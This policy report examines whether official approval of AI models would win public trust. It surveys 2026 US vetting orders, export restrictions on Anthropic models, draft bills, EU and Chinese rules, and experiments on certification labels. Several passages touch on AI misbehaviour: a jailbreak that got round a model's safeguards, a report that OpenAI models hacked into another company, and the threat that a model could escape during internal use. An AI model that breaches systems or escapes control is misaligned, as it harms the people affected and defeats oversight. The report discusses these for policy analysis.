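The calculation changes if the public can see every submission and its outcome. The careful regulator refuses 125 products in 1,000 and the lax one refuses 65, so each refusal multiplies the odds that a regulator is careful by 1.92. A bad approval now multiplies the odds that it is lax by 4, because the lax regulator makes 80 bad approvals per 1,000 submissions and the careful one makes 20. Two refusals nearly cancel one bad approval, since 1.92 times 1.92 is about 3.7. Clean approvals no longer count as evidence, because both regulators produce 855 of them.

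Because refusals are rarer than approvals, they reduce the number of submissions needed by less than one might expect. The careful regulator would need about 16 submissions to refuse two products, and about 23 to approve 20. The greater advantage of refusals is speed. A refusal counts as soon as people learn of it, but nobody can call an approval clean until the product has been in use long enough for harm to appear.

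Refusals are informative only because the careful regulator catches more unsafe products. Both regulators refuse 45 safe ones. If outsiders could confirm that a refused product was dangerous, that refusal would shift the odds by 4 to 1 toward the regulator being careful, enough to cancel a bad approval. Refusing a product they could confirm was safe would not change the odds. An agency that did not publish its reasons could look careful by refusing safe products.

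People seem to reward visible caution. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which participants judged eight events at a nuclear plant. The managers spotted a real danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly saw that all was well, and then either told the public or kept quiet. Managers who shut the plant and warned residents because of a faulty alarm gained more trust than managers who openly dealt with a real danger. Those who missed a danger and admitted it lost some trust, and those who covered it up lost far more. The researchers found the same pattern in other settings, including the licensing of new drugs.

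The researchers called their results preliminary. They had tested only single events, and they pointed out that the boy who cried wolf lost his audience through repetition. Needless refusals also harm people when the product is a treatment, as AIDS activists told the FDA in 1988.

### What fair procedure can do

The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people defer to authorities mainly because of how those authorities reach decisions. In *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?* (Tyler, 2007), he identifies four things that make a procedure seem fair: people can state their case, the decision-maker is neutral, officials treat people with respect, and people believe the officials mean well. An earlier article, *What is procedural justice*, also considered whether people can get errors corrected.

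Tyler and Yuen Huo interviewed 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. People's views of the procedure and of the officials' trustworthiness accounted for 79% of the variation in how far they deferred to the courts. Adding whether the decision was favourable, and whether it was fair, raised this to only 82%. For the police, the figures were 84% and 85%.

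These percentages are so high partly because the researchers measured deference and trust with nearly the same questions, which each person answered in a single interview. They counted people as more deferential if they liked the official and thought the official had done a good job, and as more trusting if they thought the official had tried to do right by them.

Procedure played a smaller role in experiments on public policy. Swedish political scientists ran 27 experiments on questions such as whether schools should ban religious symbols, varying both the decision and how it was reached. Getting the outcome they wanted affected people's willingness to accept a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. It also made them see the procedure as fairer. In another experiment, about 1,000 adults considered a local ban on begging, and holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision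 to councillors made no significant difference.

An approval resembles these policy decisions more than a traffic stop, because it affects many people who never meet an official. Fair procedure may build a regulator's legitimacy over the years, but it is unlikely to win over many opponents of a particular mast. American hearings on masts did not meet even Tyler's standard, because residents who feared for their health could speak only to officials who had no power to rule on safety.

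### The conditions for deference

Together, the cases and experiments suggest eight conditions that make deference more likely, though the quality of the evidence varies greatly.

| Condition | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The review was thorough and people know what it covered | Germans trusted a vaccine more after a fuller review, and short explanations changed Americans' choice of drugs | Experiments with hypothetical choices |
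| Officials do not add protections that seem to contradict their reassurance | Studies of precautions against radio waves | Experiments with small effects |
| Officials show caution openly and admit mistakes | Eiser and White | Small experiments |
| People already think well of the product | Comparison of the nuclear and drug industries | Small experiments |
| The regulator does not seem to serve a party | Timing of vaccine approval around the 2020 election | Experiments, supported by polls |
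| People get a hearing and reasons | Tyler | Surveys; experiments find a weaker effect |
| A trusted intermediary repeats the verdict | Doctors prescribing drugs | Mostly comparison of cases, and polls |
| People can decline the product, and those exposed to it benefit | Drugs compared with masts | Comparison of cases only |

The ability to decline may be the most important condition for explaining opposition, though it has the weakest evidence behind it. A patient who doubts a drug can choose not to take it, and the disagreement usually ends there. Someone who doubts the safety of a nearby phone mast can act on the doubt only by complaining, suing or campaigning. Vaccine mandates made many reluctant workers' situation more like that of the mast's neighbours. Approval was then used to justify compulsion, so people who resented the mandate had a reason to attack the approval as well. An experiment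 could test this by telling people about the same approved product and varying only whether they could refuse it, but none of the experiments on vaccines or masts did so.

An approved product can meet resistance even when its use is voluntary, as when hospitals and insurers resisted the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Local power to object does not always prevent conflict either, as the Swiss dispute over 5G shows.

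## What official checking of AI models exists today, and what has been proposed?

Neither the United States nor the European Union makes AI developers wait for official permission before they release a model. China requires permission for AI services offered to its public, though mainly to control the content they produce. In 2026, the White House considered a system similar to drug approval, rejected it in an order signed on 2 June, and ten days later restricted two models already on the market.

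### The order of 2 June

By spring 2026, the best models could find and exploit software flaws very quickly, and the AI company Anthropic had withheld its model Mythos from the public for safety reasons. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that the Trump administration, which had spent its first year dismantling earlier AI safety rules, began to consider vetting new models. On 6 May, White House economic adviser Hassett compared the planned vetting to the approval of "an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

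Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off hours before the ceremony, because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China, as Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reported. The law firm analysis Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the abandoned draft reportedly asked developers for access up to 90 days before release. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut this to 30 days and set up the following process:

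1. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, works with other departments on a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and on a threshold for concern.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get it early so that they can strengthen their defences.
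4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release, though some press reports count them back from public release instead. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It covers only hacking, so a model that gave dangerous medical advice or helped someone build a biological weapon could fall below the threshold. The Commerce Department has separate agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

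Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline but refused to publish it. The benchmark and the threshold were classified under the order, but the framework was not. An official said the White House would not share a document with the whole world merely because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Outsiders know about the framework from leaks, many of them collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either term. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the strongest Chinese models, which are among those that most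 worry U.S. officials. Several officials from different agencies run the review, and no single agency is in charge.

People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticized the White House for keeping its framework for evaluating AI models secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Forlini adds that it may not inspire public confidence, especially since OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In September, a coalition of advocates told the president that the framework must be public (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

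Publishing the review would not make it an approval, however. Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* points out that an intelligence agency can examine a model and learn what it can do without judging it safe for anyone else. An agency might even value the hacking ability that makes a model dangerous to the public.

### The June letter to Anthropic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person lived, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers, although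 Lutnick had not ordered a complete shutdown.

The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as shipping it to that person's country. Anthropic could not easily separate American from foreign users at that scale, so it disabled the models for everyone, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

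Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could serve military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026). He did not set out the evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It argued that the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In a later statement, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon. Most of this account comes from Anthropic. The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the restriction was an overreaction.

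On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, which he could change "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

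The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the department can send to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule he cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas his letter covered nearly all foreigners. It also questions whether people who type a question and read the reply have received an export, because they never see the model's code or its weights, the numbers set during training. At least one company sued on these grounds on 23 June.

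Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Asked how the government would persuade the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the June process. Developers may therefore feel they have little choice about taking part. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request and then complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

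### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers have proposed replacing these arrangements with a statute, and their proposals differ most in who has to persuade whom. A June 2026 House draft relies mainly on disclosure, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote that draft, later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put civilians rather than intelligence agencies in charge of oversight.

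*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that went further. It would require companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. When the terms leaked, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the tests and how much power the government should have. Another September proposal would give the government access to models for 45 days before release, compared with 30 under the June order.

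In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety campaigners called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had promised to rewrite a clause overriding some state laws.

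The burden of proof therefore differs in each case. A drug company must convince the FDA before it can sell a drug. Under the Senate draft, officials would decide and the company could sue. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to convince a judge before they could stop a release, which would be hard for a risk that nobody had yet seen in practice.

### The September accord and the December deadline

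On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord contained no dates until the companies met the president's AI task force on 3 December.

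Each company has now promised that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

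Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the labs' promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five dated commitments requires anyone to publish an audit. An auditor who found a serious problem could tell the company, but the commitments give the auditor no power to stop a release. The company also chooses and hires its auditor, whereas a drug company cannot choose its FDA reviewer.

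### Europe and China

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

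The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though developers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need its approval before releasing a model. Those who signed a voluntary code of practice send the Commission a report on each high-risk model at about the time of release, and they have to publish a summary only if that would help reduce the risk.

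China comes closer to approval regulation. Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under the official technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer.

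Provincial officials check the application before passing it to the national regulator, which publishes the names of registered services. The list had 302 entries at the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and it has kept growing. Apps built on a registered model must display its name and registration number. A Chinese user can therefore check whether a service has been through the process, which an American cannot do. The user cannot see the test results or learn which applicants failed. The tests mostly cover what a model says, so they are of little use for judging whether it could help someone attack a computer network.

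### What a member of the public can find out

| Arrangement | What the check covers | Who sees the results | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Hacking ability | The government and, where officials think it appropriate, the developer | Nobody under the order |
| Commerce letter, June 2026 | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce officials | The Commerce Secretary, after release |
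| Senate draft, September 2026 | Catastrophic risks | Undecided | The government, subject to the courts |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies' own safety controls | The company, its auditor and its board | Nobody outside the company |
| EU AI Act | The developer's handling of systemic risks | The Commission; the public sees a summary of training data | The Commission, after release |
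| China's registration rules | Mostly the content of answers | The regulator; the public sees a list of names | The regulator, before release |
| FDA drug approval | Benefits and risks for a stated use | The FDA; the public sees the label and the main trial results | The FDA, before sale |

When the FDA approves a drug, anyone can find out which use it approved, what the trials showed and which side effects doctors should watch for. No arrangement for checking AI models gives the public a verdict like that. People cannot defer to a finding they never hear about, so even very thorough classified tests could do little for public trust in a particular model. The Commerce letter is the only case in the table where an American official took a model away from its users, and the public learned the details from the company and the press.

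### The case for approval

Supporters of mandatory review argue that only a binding rule can reach a developer who would rather not cooperate. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this the central flaw of the June order, which cannot compel a reckless company or one that cooperates today and changes its mind next year. The article acknowledges that AI is harder to test than a drug with a known formula, but proposes starting with hacking, where a test can have a clear result because a model either exploits a vulnerability or fails to. The government is already building such a benchmark under the June order, so on this view, making review mandatory requires only a political decision.

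Approval could also begin earlier than a drug-style check before sale. *Certified Safe* (Cole Salvador, 2024) proposes that developers need permission before a very large training run and again before release, with monitoring afterwards. Permission before training would matter because a company can use a model internally for months before selling it, and the model could escape or be stolen during that time. The scheme would cover only the largest projects, to spare everyone else the cost.

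A third argument is that approval would make government decisions more predictable. Even Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), argues that the current informal system may be worse, because a regulator set up by Congress would at least have to give public reasons, hear criticism and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Anthropic objected to the letter but also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

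Formal approval would not have entirely prevented the June dispute. Researchers can find a way round a model's safeguards after any review, and Anthropic had already spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. But a statute could have settled beforehand how serious a flaw must be to justify withdrawing a model, and how a company can contest the decision.

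### The case against approval

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier models. Regulators would struggle to define the product, because other companies adapt a model and connect it to their own software after release. Responsibility would be split among all of them. The harms are also harder to predict than a drug's. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter kinds of regulation while testing methods improve, since approval based on weak tests would mean little.

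Other critics, including Castro, focus on delay, which matters more the longer the review takes. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months. A 30-day review would delay each model by a month, but the company could still release six a year. If the review took ten months, the FDA's target for an ordinary drug application, the company would have finished five newer models by the time the public got the first one. Reviews of frontier models would have to be much faster than drug reviews, and a faster review leaves less time to find problems.

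Delay can also reduce safety. Security teams use the same models to find and repair flaws, and Axios reported that the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 weakened the cyber defences of American allies. A supporter of review could answer that trusted partners might use a model during the review, as the June order already allows. That would help hospitals and banks on the list of partners, but not small businesses left off it.

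Approval may also favour the largest companies. A $10 million review would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year, but 10% for one earning $100 million. Exempting smaller developers would spare them the expense, but Nolan found that some also worried about being left out, because customers might prefer models that looked "government-approved". Approved models would have a greater advantage if approval raised trust. One possible answer is to let any developer apply and base fees on revenue, though open-weight developers would still face the problem that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

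The last common objection is that politicians would abuse the power. Londoño expects an AI regulator to punish companies the government dislikes, and he thinks the danger is greater for a product that generates speech. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted the company. Other officials later looked for ways around the designation. Sexton replies that the White House already decides case by case. The June letter strengthened this argument, because Lutnick restricted a model without any approval law. Londoño draws a similar lesson, and although he and Sexton disagree about mandatory vetting, both want Congress to limit what officials may do.

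## Would people believe an approved AI model was safe?

No American or European authority has yet approved or refused a frontier model before its release, so nobody can observe whether approval would reassure the public. Researchers have instead described hypothetical AI products, varied who had checked them, and asked people which ones they would trust or use. Pollsters, by contrast, have asked whether official checks should exist.

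### FDA approval of medical AI

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the experiments, reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic with a rash, where a booth photographs it and an AI model gives a first diagnosis. In this conjoint experiment, each person chose between two visits six times and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The visits varied in whether the FDA had approved the AI, whether the Mayo Clinic (a famous American hospital group) or the local hospital had certified it, whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed compared with doctors, and what data its developers had trained it on.

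FDA approval raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 11.1 percentage points. When only one of the two visits had approval, people would choose the approved one about 61% of the time. Mayo Clinic certification had the same effect, and local hospital certification added 7.8 points.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which 340 American volunteers imagined that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. They compared 16 pairs of product labels and said which watch they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. Only some of the labels mentioned regulatory approval.

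| What people learned about the AI | Choice of visit for a rash | Trust in the watch | Willingness to use the watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator had approved it | +11.1 points | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| A doctor or other clinician was involved | +18.4 | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| It performed very well rather than badly | +32.5 | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| The Mayo Clinic (rash) or medical experts (watch) had endorsed it | +11.1 | +7.3 | +9.0 |

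Performance seems to matter far more than approval in the rash experiment because the researchers chose a wide range of performance. The 32.5-point gap is between an AI that is better than a specialist and one that is worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly install. The gap between an AI as good as a general practitioner and one better than a specialist was about 13 points, only a little more than the effect of approval.

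Respondents also took the AI's stated performance as fact. A real patient would hear from the company selling an AI that it beats specialists, and could not check the claim. The main purpose of approval is to establish such facts, so the experiment measured what approval adds once people know how good the product is. Approval might count for more with people who know nothing else about the AI, because they could treat it as a sign of good performance. Bracic and colleagues could not test this, because their design averages over all combinations of features and every visit included a statement about performance.

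Approval raised trust in the watch more than anything else on the label, but it came fourth for willingness to use the watch, behind a doctor's oversight, evidence that the watch improved on usual care, and accuracy. In a second experiment, the volunteers rated labels one at a time. Mentioning approval roughly doubled the odds of a more favourable answer on whether the label gave them all the information they needed, but had no clear effect on whether it helped them decide. People who saw an official verdict seem to have deferred to it and felt less need for further facts. The volunteers gave no weight to how the manufacturer would look for malfunctions after launch.

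### Whom approval reassures

Approval appeals most to people who already view the product favourably. Mentioning approval raised willingness to use the watch by 18.7 points among volunteers who had a medical check-up in the past year, compared with 4.0 points among the other volunteers. The effect was also more than three times as large among volunteers who understood written health information well as among those who did not. The volunteers came from a national registry of people willing to take part in health research, and nearly four in five had a university degree, so the average effect might be smaller in the general population.

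*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 2023 survey. The researchers asked 982 American adults to imagine that they had diabetes and that their doctor used AI to look for eye damage. Two-thirds said it was fairly or very true that FDA approval of the AI was important to them. People who were comfortable with the AI cared more about approval, as did people who were comfortable with hospitals or private companies making the tool. The researchers had expected those comfortable with the AI to care less, on the theory that trust reduces the need for supervision.

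Republicans, independents, and Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely to consider approval important. If 75% of Democrats with a given background thought approval important, the researchers' model implies that about 56% of otherwise similar Republicans would. The survey shows which attitudes go together, but not whether comfort with AI makes people want approval or both come from a general confidence in institutions. Either way, the people an approval would most need to persuade care least about it. Similarly, in the vaccine experiments, the type of clearance mattered most to people who already believed that vaccines were safe.

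Both American surveys on the FDA's role were also done before confidence in the agency fell, mainly among Democrats. Bracic and colleagues collected their answers between 11 December 2024 and 1 January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office. FDA approval may now have less effect on which AI tool people choose, and Republicans may no longer value it less than Democrats do.

### Certification labels

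Several European experiments have tested private certification labels, which companies need not obtain before they sell an AI system.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in both systems from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and then rated them again, assuming each had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

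The true effect of a label is probably smaller than these increases. The same people gave both ratings, and in between they answered questions about whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. The study had no control group that gave two ratings without hearing about a label.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by deciding at random who saw a label. In the first two of their three experiments, which Portugal's public science foundation supported, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to screen candidates. Those who saw a label had more trust in the system and were more willing to use it. But the size of the effect varied enormously. On a seven-point scale of trust in the system's competence, the label added about 1 point among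 128 people whom the researchers had recruited through social media and personal messages, and between 2 and 2.6 points among 232 more. The third experiment used 846 people chosen to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, and there the label added only 0.8. The best sample produced the smallest effect.

People seem to draw wider conclusions from a label than its criteria justify. The Swiss label covered data security, privacy, continuity of service and fair treatment of users. It did not certify how often an AI reached the right diagnosis or picked the right job candidate, yet people trusted labelled AI systems more to make those decisions. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the second of de Almeida and colleagues' experiments, a label that listed seven principles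 of trustworthy AI raised trust about half a point more than a plain one, although the list included no test results. In the third, the label worked about as well for a music recommender as for a system that screened job applicants.

If the public responds to official approval in the same way, a regulator with weak tests could at first reassure people almost as well as one with strong tests. Approval of a frontier model would be especially easy to misread, because officials might check only whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and users could conclude that its medical or financial advice was sound.

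### Products without a label

Labelling one AI system can reduce trust in unlabelled ones. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, half of the British participants judged one labelled and one unlabelled system, while the other half judged two unlabelled systems. People who had seen a labelled system rated the unlabelled one 3.92 out of 7 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who had not. They were also less willing to use it. The unlabelled system lost more than a third as much as the labelled system gained.

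The design probably exaggerated the contrast, because participants read an explicit statement that the unlabelled system had not received a certification label, and real products seldom carry such statements. Still, the result gives small AI developers some reason to fear being left out of an official review. If a law covered only the largest developers, a small company's model would lack approval because it was exempt, and customers might think it had failed the review.

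Whether that loss of trust is harmful depends on why the label is missing. If untested models are more dangerous, people ought to trust them less. If a safe model has no label because the regulator has a long queue or does not accept applications from small firms, the missing label misleads people.

### The name on the certificate

Not every experiment has found that labels work. In *In seal we trust*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals of trust for AI systems generally had no effect, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals that verified the AI system itself, but they understood these less well than other kinds.

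This result fits the American evidence. In the skin-rash experiment, the FDA's approval had as much effect as the Mayo Clinic's certificate, which has no legal force, and more than a local hospital's. Respondents seem to have valued a well-known national name, whether or not it belonged to the government. A new AI regulator would have legal power but would not be well known.

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people in Germany, most of whom worked with AI, about AI labels modelled on the energy ratings of washing machines (*Bridging the Communication Gap*, 2025). Their trust depended most on the credibility of the labelling authority and how easy the label was to use. They disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. The Swiss interviewees were firmer, wanting auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audited, and one suggested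 a non-governmental organisation with no vested interest.

Fischer and colleagues also describe a theory that could explain the conflicting results on labels. In this theory, a label helps most when people find a product moderately trustworthy, adds little when they already trust it, and cannot overcome strong distrust. If the theory is right, approval would do little to reassure the people who are most afraid of frontier models.

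### After people have used the system

The experiments described above all measured first impressions. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that advises businesses on AI, describes an experiment in which 644 people worked with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. Before they began, those who believed the system was certified trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, the certificate had no direct effect on trust or vigilance, and trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been.

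When a system was unreliable, people were more disappointed if it had a certificate, and this disappointment reduced their trust. But the certificate also made them more likely to follow the unreliable system's advice when that advice was correct. These findings come from a summary written for business clients that leaves out much of the detail, so its figures deserve some caution.

Users of a chatbot would soon form their own opinion of its everyday answers, so official approval would have little effect on their trust in those answers. But they could not learn from experience whether the model would help someone else design a pathogen. Approval might influence their views of such dangers for years, until a disaster or leak gave them other evidence.

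### From a skin scanner to a frontier model

The experiments differ from a real approval of a frontier model in several ways, most of which suggest the real effect would be smaller.

People who answer a survey don't have to live with their choices. Many unvaccinated Americans said that full approval would make them more likely to get a COVID-19 vaccine, but the actual approval had at most a modest effect on vaccination. People in the rash experiment also read a short list of all the AI's features, whereas patients seldom learn even that their clinic uses AI. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

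The medical tools also have a single purpose. A patient using a skin scanner wants to know whether its diagnosis is likely to be correct, and approval covers that. A frontier model can write software, discuss a divorce and explain chemistry, and its approval would often cover something the user had not asked about, such as whether the model could help someone else attack a computer network.

Participants in these experiments saw that the FDA had approved the AI, or that a panel of experts had checked it, but saw no one dispute the verdict. This may be the most serious limitation. A real approval of a frontier model would attract criticism from campaigners who thought the tests too weak, from competitors, and from politicians opposed to whoever ran the agency. The history of vaccines and phone masts suggests that people's reactions depend heavily on such disputes. A better experiment would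 show everyone the same approval, then show some participants a scientist's criticism of it, others a politician's, and others no criticism.

However, participants in the medical experiments could infer little from the absence of approval, since many products are sold without it. If a law instead required every frontier model to pass before release, people might come to take approval for granted, as they do with medicines, and use the models without thinking about safety. They would appear indifferent in surveys, but in practice they would be deferring to the approval.

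### What voters say about mandatory review

Polls show strong support for checking AI models before release. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which studies policy on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters. It ran the poll itself and recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. These are some of the results from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

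| Question | For the official check | For the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Formal review, with a comparison to new drugs, or mostly company testing | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Support or oppose a formal review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
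| Support or oppose government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

Most Democrats (70%) and Republicans (62%) favoured required review, but only half of voters aged 18 to 34 did, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

The wording of some questions favored the official option. In the comparison with new drugs, the alternative was a government that would "step in mainly after problems occur", which few people would find attractive. The question on required and voluntary review gave no arguments for either side, but in the published questionnaire it came shortly after one that listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as dangers the tests might catch. That earlier question also included the objection that testing could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American AI down, and it had the lowest support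 for the official check. Even there, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, so wording can explain part of the majority but hardly all of it.

The alternative people are offered can matter even more. When the institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban. When the choice was between the same ban and mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban.

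Respondents to these questions were asked whether companies should have to "submit" their models for review, but they were not told whether officials could block the release of a model that failed, how long the review would take, or whether the public would see the results. The poll is therefore clearer evidence of support for compulsory testing than for approval regulation, in which the authority can refuse to allow a release. It also included no question about whether people would believe the result of a review.

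The institute also found that only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passed a law, and another 20% would let states set their own rules. Pre-empting state laws would therefore attach an unpopular policy to federal approval, which is popular.

### Whom people trust to do the checking

Support drops when pollsters ask about the people who would run the system. In an international survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 54% of people across 31 countries. In a June 2026 survey by Verasight, the polling firm that ran the rash experiment, 56% of Americans had no view on whether the government or an AI company was the better judge of a model's safety.

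That figure contrasts with the AI Policy Institute's poll of the same month, in which only 14% were unsure whether the government or companies should lead on safety standards. But the institute asked about responsibility rather than competence. Someone may think the government should check dangerous products without having any idea whether officials would do it better than the company's engineers. The institute's question also described two policies and asked people to pick one, which can draw an answer from people who had never considered the subject.

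People's answers also depend on which government they have in mind. When the question described work that the federal government, then under Trump, was already doing with AI companies, 65% of Republicans supported national security testing, compared with 56% of Democrats. Democrats were somewhat more likely to prefer government-led standards in general, by 67% to 61%. Neither gap is large, but the direction changed with the question, much as Republicans' and Democrats' trust in the FDA moved in opposite directions after the change of president.

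In studies, people tend to prefer AI overseers that have no commercial interest. In an online experiment on who should certify companies' AI systems, consumers approved most of government, followed by non-profit and then for-profit certifiers. In a separate poll, 74% wanted a bipartisan agency to oversee AI. No such agency exists, so the poll measured support for the idea, and nobody has tested whether people would trust the officials running it.

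### Wanting a rule and distrusting whoever applies it

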